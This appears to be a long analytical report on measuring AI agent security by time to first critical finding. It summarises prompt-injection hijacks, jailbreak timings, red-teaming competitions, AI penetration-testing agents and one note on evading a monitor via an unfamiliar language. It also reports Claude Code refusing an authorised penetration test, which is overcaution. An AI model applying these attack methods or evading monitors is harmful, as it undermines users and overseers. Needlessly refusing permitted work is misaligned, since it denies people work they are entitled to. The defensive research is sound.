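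Broad permissions can let an attacker compromise many agents through one. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service on which companies run their own agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news report, describes how researchers at Zenity Labs used one prompt injection against one public agent to compromise every other agent in the same account and region. The default permissions made this possible. When Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported a similar problem, Amazon added a warning to its documentation that the defaults weren't meant for live use.

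"Fixed" can therefore mean different things. Amazon declined to permanently fix another AgentCore flaw (CVSS 7.5) and advised customers to use a different network mode, according to PointGuard AI's *Bedrock Agents Escaped the Sandbox and Shared Each Other's Memories*. Amazon's cloud division fixed a third flaw by changing its own servers by 31 July, and customers had to do nothing (AWS, 2026). A retailer whose supplier relied on the default permissions would have been protected from only the third flaw.

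The three findings in Claude for Chrome suggest that how much access an attacker needs, and how much they can do with it, are better signs of progress than the dates of the findings. An attacker using Koi's flaw needed only to have the user visit a website. LayerX's and Manifold's attacks both needed a malicious extension in the user's browser. Before Manifold's finding, Anthropic had limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, so Manifold could start nine built-in tasks but couldn't give arbitrary instructions. The product still had an open flaw in July 2026, but attackers needed more access to exploit it and got less from it than in December.

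### What bounty programmes count

Several of these reports went through the makers' own reporting programmes, whose rules determine whether a finding counts. According to Mindgard, Google's page of known issues for Antigravity excluded two kinds of report from its bounty: data theft through planted text, and planted text that made the agent run commands when the user's settings allowed it to run them automatically. Google still wanted reports of planted text that made the agent run commands when the user had switched automatic commands off.

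This is a reasonable way to avoid paying repeatedly for a weakness that Google already knows about. But if a tester stole a user's files through prompt injection, the report could be ruled invalid, and the programme's recorded time to first critical finding would keep increasing. A maker could truthfully announce that its bounty had gone a year without a valid report of data theft, even if anyone could steal data in ten minutes. Mindgard says Google widened the description of the first exclusion on 25 November, a week after launch, which would have made some later reports ineligible too.

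Anthropic handled Koi's report through HackerOne. It confirmed the flaw within a day and fixed the extension on 15 January 2026. It closed the report on 27 January, then reopened it two days later because older versions of the extension were still exposed through another company's software. That company fixed its part on 19 February, and the report closed for good on 24 February. The repair took 20 days from the report for users with the latest version and up to about two months for everyone else.

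Manifold also reported its findings through Anthropic's bounty, and the vulnerable code stayed the same through eight updates, according to TechRadar. Koi called Anthropic's security team responsive, but Manifold's experience was clearly worse. Both companies dealt with the same programme for the same product within about seven months, so how a maker handles one report is a poor guide to how it will handle the next.

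### The missing failures

Tracebit's negative result for Codex and Claude is rare in this record. It appears at the end of the Gemini CLI report, in answer to a reader's question, with no mention of how long the company tried. If Tracebit had found nothing in Gemini CLI either, it would probably have published nothing about any of the three.

Leaving out the failures removes most of what the times could reveal. Take the weak and strong products from earlier, which yield a critical finding after 8 and 80 hours on average. A hundred testers try each one separately, give up after eight hours, and publish only if they succeed:

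| | Weak product | Strong product |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who find a critical flaw | 63 | 10 |
| Average time they publish | 3.3 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Testers who publish nothing | 37 | 90 |

The strong product is ten times as hard to break, but its published times are only about 36 minutes longer on average. Nearly all the evidence is in the bottom row. A short published time mainly shows that testers don't spend long on a product before giving up.

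Commissioned tests could fill part of the gap, because the testing firm also sees the tests that find nothing serious. Shadow AI Watch reports that 29 percent of all security assessments by the firm CyberCX in 2025 contained at least one severe finding, down from 33 percent in 2023. These figures cover many kinds of system, so they can't serve as a base rate for agents, but they do show that a record in which every product has a serious flaw is unusual. However, pooled figures don't show how long it took to reach the first severe finding, and the client usually decides whether anyone else sees the individual report.

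Fame further distorts the time from launch to first critical finding. depthfirst says more than 100,000 developers trusted OpenClaw when it examined the product, and Branquinho writes that excitement on social media helped draw Ethiack to it. If 200 people independently began testing the strong product at the same time, the first would find a critical flaw after 24 minutes on average, while one person testing an obscure weak product would need eight hours. Measured from launch, the better product would look twenty times worse, and the retailer's email assistant, at 190 days, would look better than either.

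A public policy on reporting flaws can also attract testers. CodeWall says its agent proposed McKinsey as a target partly because the firm had one, and Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) later added details of the programme that had invited such tests. A company with an equally open database but no such policy might never have appeared in the table.

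## Does the time tell products apart when the same attackers test them all?

When the same people attack several products, a difference in the times can't be due to one product attracting better testers. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks systems from most of the leading AI companies. Two public competitions have also let hundreds of people attack the same set of agents. The results separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, although every model failed.

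### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI times its attacks on misuse safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or having a second model block dangerous answers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The testers wanted a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. A universal jailbreak is much harder to achieve than a single harmful answer, so it is a reasonable counterpart to a critical finding.

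The two times measure different kinds of work. The testers broke the first system with an already public attack, so they spent the ten minutes finding and applying it. For the second system, they had to invent a new attack. If the first system's maker had blocked that one public attack, the testers might have needed hours there too. They can also try their new attack on the next system and might break it in minutes. A system's time therefore depends partly on when the team tests it.

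Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If both times came from the same exponential distribution, the second would be at least 40 times the first in about 1 in 41 comparisons. But the size of the difference is very uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two mean times runs from about 1 to 1,560. AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress, after testing more than 30 systems, so the typical improvement may be smaller.

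Xander Davies leads the team. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls the time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. He also gives approximate times for other comparisons:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
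| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The kind of request affected the time almost as much as the six months between the two systems did. Companies have concentrated their defences on biological misuse, and AISI found that some models answered certain other malicious requests without any jailbreak. A retailer choosing an email assistant would therefore learn very little from a five-hour result on biological misuse.

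Attackers broke open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, about as quickly as the less well defended closed ones. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes such a model refuse and switch off any monitoring around it. The maker can't patch copies that other people already have.

### Timings since 2025

AISI has timed at least one more attack since then. It needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to the model's system card, a document describing its safety tests that OpenAI published in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six hours apply to an earlier version than the one customers received. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

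The drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker, because the earlier time was for biology and makers defend the two areas separately.

OpenAI reported a refusal rate instead of a time for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. It said Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request were equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average against Astra and between two and three against Sol. But a fixed set of tests can't show how long an expert would need to invent an attack outside the set. The rates also measure only the models' own refusals, while AISI's testers had to get past the surrounding safeguards as well.

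Expert hours may also be becoming a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team that uses it could report fewer expert hours on a system whose safeguards hadn't changed, because computers would do more of the searching.

AISI's comparisons also depend on companies giving it access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release in September 2026. AISI could still test such a model later, but it would then be measuring the time for safeguards that its testers had no chance to help improve before launch.

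### Two public competitions

The competitions provide far more data. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran both with support from AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, whose results came out in March 2026.

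| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the main results |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |

In the first competition, participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. The second competition allowed only planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final reply with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

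The similar averages of 29 and 31 are therefore mostly a coincidence. They also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the second competition, participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attacks, or about eight for each success. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports one violation every 25 chats for the first competition, slightly fewer than the 29 attempts calculated from the competition's totals.

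### What the average hides

The average of 31 attempts conceals large differences between models. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The last two columns of this table follow from those rates, assuming that every attempt on a model has the same chance of success:

| Model | Success rate | Attempts per success | Attempts for an even chance of a first success |
|---|---|---|---|
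| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 | 138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 | 53 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 | 8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models also did much better than most. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that attack success rates in the first competition ranged from 1.5 to 6.7 percent, or one success every 15 to 67 attempts. Claude models again did best. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants had already learned what worked on the other models, so its rate may be too high.

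Attack difficulty varies as much between tasks as between models. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.5 percent chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or attracted far fewer attempts. For those 24, the number of attempts to a first success is censored, meaning we know only that it exceeds the number made, and the model's average of 200 would be a poor estimate of it.

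The type of attack matters too. In the first competition, Zou and colleagues found that attacks using planted instructions succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, while attacks through direct conversation succeeded 5.7 percent of the time. Both rates are higher than the 3.4 percent implied by the competition's totals, so they must use a different denominator. The nearly fivefold difference is more useful than either rate. It suggests a greater risk for an email assistant, which has to read whatever strangers send, including planted instructions.

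An average also gives little information about the first success, because participants reused attacks that worked. In the second competition, the success rates of several models rose sharply between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective approach and applied it repeatedly. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 of those attacks came from one participant.

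The successes aren't separate flaws, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a slightly reworded attack as a new success. Nobody repaired the models between attempts either. Successes therefore accumulated at a roughly constant rate on each model, unlike the *k*/*t* pattern that Brady and colleagues found in software testing.

### One, ten and a hundred tries

Zou and colleagues then measured how quickly models fell to attacks that people had already found. They selected 4,700 successful attacks from the first competition and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part:

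| Attacks tried per scenario | Share of scenarios in which the agent broke its rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 60 percent, depending on the model |
| 10 | Close to 100 percent for most models |
| 100 | Nearly all, for most models |

These attacks worked far better than a typical attempt in the competition. If every attempt had a 3.4 percent chance of success, ten tries would break only about 30 percent of scenarios. An attacker with a good collection of attacks can therefore skip most of the search, as AISI's testers did when they broke a system in ten minutes.

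The best and worst models differed by a factor of three after one try, but hardly at all after a hundred. A comparison of products therefore has to state how many tries the attackers had, and it will be more informative if they had few. A regulator who asked only whether each agent eventually failed would get the same answer for nearly all of them.

### Do the rankings hold?

The second competition was well designed for ranking models. The organisers hid the models' names and showed the models to each participant in a different order, so a model's reputation couldn't affect how many people attacked it. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks didn't clearly succeed more often on the models with more attackers.

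The ranking still relies on a small group. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, or roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. A different 50 might have been better at attacking Claude and worse at attacking Gemini.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Opus 4.5 remained the strongest, with only 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeding against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest by a wide margin in the competition, but in the rerun 45 percent of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53 percent for Qwen3 VL and 51 percent for Nova 1 Premier. Most of the attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models, and only 44 against Opus, so the set may make the strongest models look more secure than they are.

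Those 44 attacks also support the ranking. They succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model, whereas none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If the models merely had different weaknesses, attacks should have failed about equally often in both directions. The pattern suggests that some models are harder to break, and that the attacks that do break them are more general.

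Rankings carry over less reliably from one kind of task to another. Attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts against agents that called software tools, 3.1 percent against agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5 percent against programming agents. Nearly every model was most vulnerable when using tools, but Opus was most vulnerable when operating a screen, where its rate was 1.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on screen tasks was 16.2 percent, almost twice its rate for tools. It would have ranked last even without the screen tasks, though by a smaller margin.

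The attackers' methods can also hide a difference between products. Franco (2026), in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, ran four families of automated attack against two newer Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that only disguised the request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. An auditor who used only disguises could have found the two models equally secure, even if they differed greatly against adaptive attacks.

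A buyer can place some trust in a large gap between models, especially if it appears in several kinds of task. The Claude models ranked highest in both competitions, even though the scenarios and most of the model versions were different. The order of two models with rates of 1.0 and 1.3 percent is much less certain and might well change with the next set of tasks.

### Capability and robustness

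There is only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to trick, though one might expect them to be better at recognising tricks. AISI compared models' robustness in the first competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

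The second competition gave almost the same result. The correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31 (R² = 0.096). With only 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong protective effect and also with none.

Capability is a poor guide to robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on GPQA, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Among the three Claude models, though, the more capable ones were also more robust. Their shared developer's training methods may explain why all three did well, with capability explaining some of the differences among them.

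Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to deliberate investment, such as extra training and separate models that check for harmful exchanges. Greater capability can make an attack easier. If an agent understands a language that its monitoring model doesn't, an attacker can use that language to avoid the monitor. The maker of an email assistant who switches to a smarter model should therefore have the assistant tested again before claiming it is more secure.

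### From a ranking to a grade

A grade depends on whether a product is secure enough, and a product can be harder to break than a rival without meeting that standard. Under the Common Criteria, attacks taking ten minutes and seven hours would both score zero for elapsed time, and needing an expert for the longer attack wouldn't by itself be enough for the lowest passing grade. At the invented audit's rate of $250 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $1,750, which many criminals could afford.

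The competitions' success rates are also hard to turn into grades. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating them as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker would usually have to find out. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the models. Both choices probably made the agents look easier to break than they are in practice. But a real agent may read thousands of messages a day. If an attacker could send Opus 4.5 a thousand emails as effective as the average attempt in the competition, about five would succeed.

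These biases distort a ranking less than a grade, but they don't cancel completely, because a company that relies heavily on filters is at a disadvantage when the organisers switch them off. A grade also requires an estimate of how much effort real attackers will make, which neither AISI's timings nor the competitions provide.

Effort can contribute to a grade if other factors count too. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The last score ranges from zero for a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to the maximum for one that is public. The scale grades individual jailbreaks rather than products, so a product could have several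 grades at once.

Anthropic's examples also show how a jailbreak's grade can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

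## How much does the time depend on the auditor?

The time depends heavily on the auditor. On one university network, an AI agent found two critical flaws in under 20 minutes, while another agent using the same language model found none in almost two hours. AI tools are also improving so quickly that times from 2025 and late 2026 aren't directly comparable.

### Ten professionals on one network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave ten security professionals and several AI agents the same target, the live computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for up to ten hours of active work. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked.

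All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw, which here meant one that gave them system or administrator access. Together they made 69 valid findings of 49 different flaws, or 1.4 findings per flaw, compared with 2.6 in the student contest. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The overlap may have been smaller than in the contest simply because the network was so large.

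The ten testers each had between 3 and 13 valid findings, a wider spread than chance would usually produce if they were equally good. Their counts of critical flaws ranged from 1 to 6, with 27 in total. Chance alone would produce almost exactly that spread among equally good testers, though ten people are too few to rule out real differences in skill.

An average of 2.7 critical flaws in ten hours is one every 3.7 hours. If ten equally skilled testers worked separately at that steady rate, the quickest would make a first critical finding after 22 minutes on average, and the slowest after almost 11 hours. A buyer comparing those two times would probably think one tester was far better than the other. The real times may have varied less, because everyone had to begin by scanning the network.

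It was also hard to measure how long each person had worked. Some professionals started a scan and came back later for the results, and the one who came first overall had already studied the network from outside before the recorded session began. Lin and colleagues found no correlation between active time at the keyboard and success.

Testers also disagreed about severity. Three of the ten didn't rate any of the critical flaws they reported as critical, and one described a default password as informational. If the time to first critical finding had been based on the testers' own ratings, those findings would not have counted.

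### The same model with different software

Lin and colleagues also built an AI agent called ARTEMIS. A supervising model hands out tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in this study, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS and several existing agents:

| Agent | Model | Valid critical flaws | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
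| ARTEMIS, second version | Several | 5 | 10 hours counted |
| ARTEMIS, first version | GPT-5 | 2 | 10 hours counted |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 2 | Under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 0 | Just under 2 hours |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | Just under 2 hours |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | Refused the task |

The second version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, with points awarded for technical difficulty as well as severity. This version cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues assume for a professional. The first version cost $18.21 an hour and outscored half of the professionals, although only 55 percent of its submissions were valid. An auditor who stopped timing at an AI agent's first report, without confirming it, would often record a flaw that didn't exist.

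Codex was the quickest to find something critical, but it then stopped. Claude Code refused, while ARTEMIS, which used the same Claude model for its sub-agents, did not. An audit can therefore end without findings for reasons that have nothing to do with the product.

Auditors also miss different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS missed because it struggled with graphical interfaces. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned when their browsers refused to load its web page. Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It then found each one at least once, in attempts limited to two hours, so its main difficulty had been noticing these flaws rather than exploiting them.

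Experience still helps people who work with AI. Teleport, a security software company, had 13 engineers search its code with language models for three months. In *We Had 13 Engineers Spend Three Months Finding Vulnerabilities with LLMs*, Picard (2026) writes that outside specialists using the same models found one of the most interesting flaws, which he credits to their expertise. In his experience, an expert using simple prompts also beats a complicated automated system.

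Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) argues instead that the software coordinating the AI agents matters more than any one model. The internet company runs hundreds of these agents over its code. A single run of its first, simpler version found only about half of the bugs that several runs found, mostly the easier ones. The two companies searched different code, so both could be right about their own. A report that names only the model therefore leaves out much of what determined the time. The Common Criteria's expertise points don't capture these differences either.

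### Eleven minutes in MONAI Label

In November 2026, Amazon described an attack in which AI agents took about 11 minutes to find a previously unknown critical flaw in MONAI Label, open-source software for labelling medical images with the help of AI. The attackers, whom Amazon links to China, gave the agents a list of university servers and told them to get in, and the agents planned the rest themselves.

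Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that the agents could write files on the server 11 minutes after they began mapping the software. They gained full control only in a later session, although a headline said that this also took 11 minutes. The flaw scores 9.8 on CVSS, so 11 minutes is still a reasonable figure for the time to a first critical finding.

Unusually, the record of this attack includes the failures, because the attackers had left their server open to the internet and Amazon could read its history. Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one target without success. They spent more than six hours on another, trying over 30,000 username and password combinations.

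The same attacker needed 11 minutes for one target and more than 16 hours for another, so the time also depends on the product. Across the three targets, the agents made one critical finding in more than 22 hours of work. Someone who heard only about MONAI Label would greatly overestimate the agents' usual speed.

### Twenty minutes in Firefox

Early in 2026, Anthropic partnered with Mozilla and used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for new flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes. By the time people had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

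The twenty minutes ended when the model reported the flaw, before anyone had confirmed it. Ben Asher and colleagues don't give the flaw's severity. The search found 22 vulnerabilities over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026). None was critical, so the time to a first critical finding in Firefox was more than two weeks.

Even a confirmed flaw after twenty minutes wouldn't show that Mozilla had been careless. Anthropic chose Firefox hoping it would be a hard test for the model, because people had already tested it thoroughly. But that testing had mostly removed flaws that earlier testers and tools could find, so by Brady and colleagues' reasoning, a new kind of tester could still find others quickly.

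Firefox is also very large. The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files, and the discovery rate is a sum over all the flaws in them. In a 60-file program with the same number of flaws per file, each equally easy to find, the first finding would take a hundred times as long on average, even though the program's makers had been no more careful.

Firefox's other defences limited what an attacker could do with these flaws. Anthropic had the model try several hundred times to turn them into working attacks, which cost about $4,000. It succeeded with only two, and only in a test version without some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into part of the browser.

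### How quickly a measured time goes out of date

Teleport found almost twice as many high-severity flaws in three months as in all of 2024 and 2025, or nearly 16 times the earlier quarterly average. The team was searching code that already existed, so most of the increase probably came from better tools and 13 dedicated engineers. A time to first finding measured in 2025 would have made the same code look much more secure.

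Lyptus Research estimated how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking, based on how long a human would need to do the tasks the models can complete. The Decoder reports that this time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, or grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year. If auditors' discovery rates rose by the same factor, the email assistant's 36 person-hours would fall to about eight in a year without any change to the assistant. This is only a rough illustration, because the two may not rise together.

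The amount of computing the auditor uses also matters. In the same study, one model's figure rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million. Two audits with the same model in the same month could therefore give quite different times if their token limits differed.

Attackers get these abilities soon after the leading companies do. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. With the same lag, an ability that first appears in a closed model in December 2026 would be in a model anyone can download by June or July 2027.

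AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a slightly shorter delay of four to seven months. On short hacking tasks, it found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had searched Firefox. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched only an older Claude model. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. A maker that relies on a time measured with the best closed model should probably assume that ordinary criminals will have similar tools within about half a year.

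Finding flaws may not remain much easier than exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from late October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks were easier to develop because the model worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

### Measuring the auditor with seeded flaws

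One way to measure an auditor's skill is to plant known flaws in a test copy of the product. If the retailer has someone plant ten flaws in a copy of the email assistant and the testers find six within their budget, their detection power for flaws of this kind is about 60 percent, though with only ten flaws the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent.

The result changes how the retailer should interpret the 36 person-hours. A real critical finding after that much work would be worse news about the assistant if the testers had found only one of the ten seeded flaws than if they had found nine, because even a weak team would have broken it. The same measurement is also useful after an audit without findings.

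The flaws have to resemble real ones, which is difficult to arrange. People who plant flaws tend to choose ones that are already understood, and an auditor may do well on those but miss something new. Old flaws from public records are realistic, but an AI auditor may remember them. Anthropic had this problem when it tested a model on Firefox. The model reproduced a high percentage of old flaws in earlier versions of the browser before it searched for new ones, but Ben Asher and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the old flaws had been in its training data.

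Cloudflare checks whether repeated runs of its system still find new bugs, and they do. It doesn't claim to know what share of bugs the system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. Seeded flaws would provide a complete list, but only of the flaws someone thought to plant.

### Dividing by a reference product

Another remedy is to have the same auditor test a second product that never changes, and compare the two times. Suppose the testers who needed 36 person-hours for the email assistant had needed 12 for a reference assistant, kept with all its flaws unrepaired. A year later, a team with better AI tools tests both the latest version of the email assistant and the same reference:

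| | First audit | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 36 person-hours | 10 person-hours |
| Reference assistant | 12 person-hours | 2 person-hours |
| Ratio | 3 | 5 |

The ratio suggests that the email assistant has become harder to break, even though the raw time fell by 72 percent. The new team was six times as fast on the reference. At that speed, it should have needed only six hours for the old version, but it needed ten for the new one.

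The calculation works if a better auditor finds every flaw faster by the same factor. Let *s* be the auditor's speed and *d*ᵢ the ease of finding flaw *i*, so that the auditor finds it at a rate of *s* × *d*ᵢ. The average time to the first finding is then 1/(*s* × *D*), where *D* is the sum of the *d*ᵢ for that product. Dividing one product's average time by the other's removes *s*:

ratio = D(reference) ÷ D(product)

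If the reference product's only flaw were behind a graphical page, ARTEMIS might never find it, and any other product would look weak by comparison. A human team could rank the same two products the other way round. The reference should therefore be the same type of product as the one being tested, with similar kinds of flaws. For an email assistant, the reference would need to be vulnerable to prompt injection and also have ordinary software mistakes.

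Chance is a bigger problem. If the times are exponentially distributed, a measured ratio of 3 has these 95 percent limits:

| Independent tests of each product | Limits for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 to 117 |
| 5 | 0.8 to 11 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.6 to 5.6 |

With one test of each product, the retailer can't tell which is harder to break, because the rise from 3 to 5 could easily be luck. Ten tests of each would at least support the conclusion that the email assistant is harder to break than the reference.

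A reference product also becomes less useful once testers know its flaws, because they can then find them in minutes and every new product appears stronger in comparison. Keeping the flaws secret delays this but makes it harder for outsiders to check the ratio.

### Rerunning the same AI auditor

An AI auditor makes repeated tests affordable. At $18.21 an hour, twenty ten-hour runs of the cheaper ARTEMIS configuration would cost about $3,600, compared with $52,500 for the hypothetical audit. An agent's maker could test each new version with the same auditor model, software and budget, and compare the times directly.

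Keeping the auditor the same is hard. Cloudflare notes that companies can change a model's settings without changing its version number, and they may withdraw the model. An open-weight model avoids both problems because the tester keeps a copy, but it starts several months behind the best closed models and falls further behind every month.

Twenty runs of the same auditor also share its blind spots, so they precisely estimate the time for that auditor only. If the maker repairs everything this auditor finds, the auditor will take longer with each version, even if another auditor could still break the product in an afternoon. The maker would also need to have the best available auditor test the product from time to time.

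## Does a late first finding go with mature security practice?

The evidence that mature security practice delays the first critical finding is weaker than one might expect. A maker with mature practice should leave fewer easy flaws for an auditor to find, but new software often goes months without a reported flaw even when the code is poor, and in one large sample the better-run projects had more reported flaws. A quick finding can be good evidence of poor practice, mainly when competent makers already know how to prevent that kind of flaw.

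### The quiet months after a release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server software. They counted only flaws shown to be exploitable and dated each by its first public report. The median time from a release to its first such flaw was 110 days, and the range was one day to more than three years.

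They then compared this wait with the time between the first and second flaws in the same release. The first wait was longer in 62 percent of releases. The first wait would be longer in only half of releases if people found flaws at a steady rate, and in fewer than half if they found the easiest flaws first. If waiting times were exponential, 62 percent would mean that the discovery rate was about 1.6 times as high after the first flaw as before it.

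Clark and colleagues call the quiet period a "honeymoon" and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. As evidence, they note that 77 percent of first flaws had survived from earlier versions, so most can't have been especially easy to find. The wait for the first flaw was also shorter, relative to the wait for the second, when the first flaw was in old code than when it was new to the release. Some versions were released with flaws that were already public, and counting these reduces the median wait to 83 days.

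The second finding may also come faster because the second flaw resembles the first, the finder reuses the same tools, or news of the first flaw attracts more people to the product. Clark and colleagues left these explanations for later work, and they had no record of the hours anyone spent searching.

They also describe a case in which better practice seemed to bring more flaws. Microsoft said that its new secure development process had reduced the number of flaws found in Windows Vista's first year to 66, compared with 119 in Windows XP. But XP had been on sale for six years by then, and people had found only 28 flaws in its first year. Judged by first years alone, XP looked more than twice as good, though it was built without the new process. Vista may still have been the better product, since attackers had spent years learning about Windows by the time it was released.

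Agent products change often, and each change brings code that attackers haven't studied. Suppose a maker releases a new version every 30 days, and flaws are reported at a steady rate, with a median wait of 110 days for the first. About 83 percent of versions would be replaced before anyone reported a flaw in them, even if the maker was careless.

But attackers often have a head start with a new agent, as Mindgard did with Antigravity, because so many agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. The quiet period is therefore likely to be short for prompt injection and longer for flaws specific to one product's code. AI auditors that can learn unfamiliar code in minutes would probably shorten both periods.

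### Do flaws become rarer as code ages?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of vulnerability discovery over long periods. If the rate was constant, years of finding and fixing flaws had done little to make software more secure.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. The study traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and found that 62 percent had been in the code from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, with original flaws taking a median of at least 2.6 years to be reported.

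People found only five of OpenBSD's original flaws in the first six months, but twelve in each half of the third year, even though 27 fewer were left to find by then. Anyone who judged OpenBSD by those first six months would have thought it had far fewer flaws than it did.

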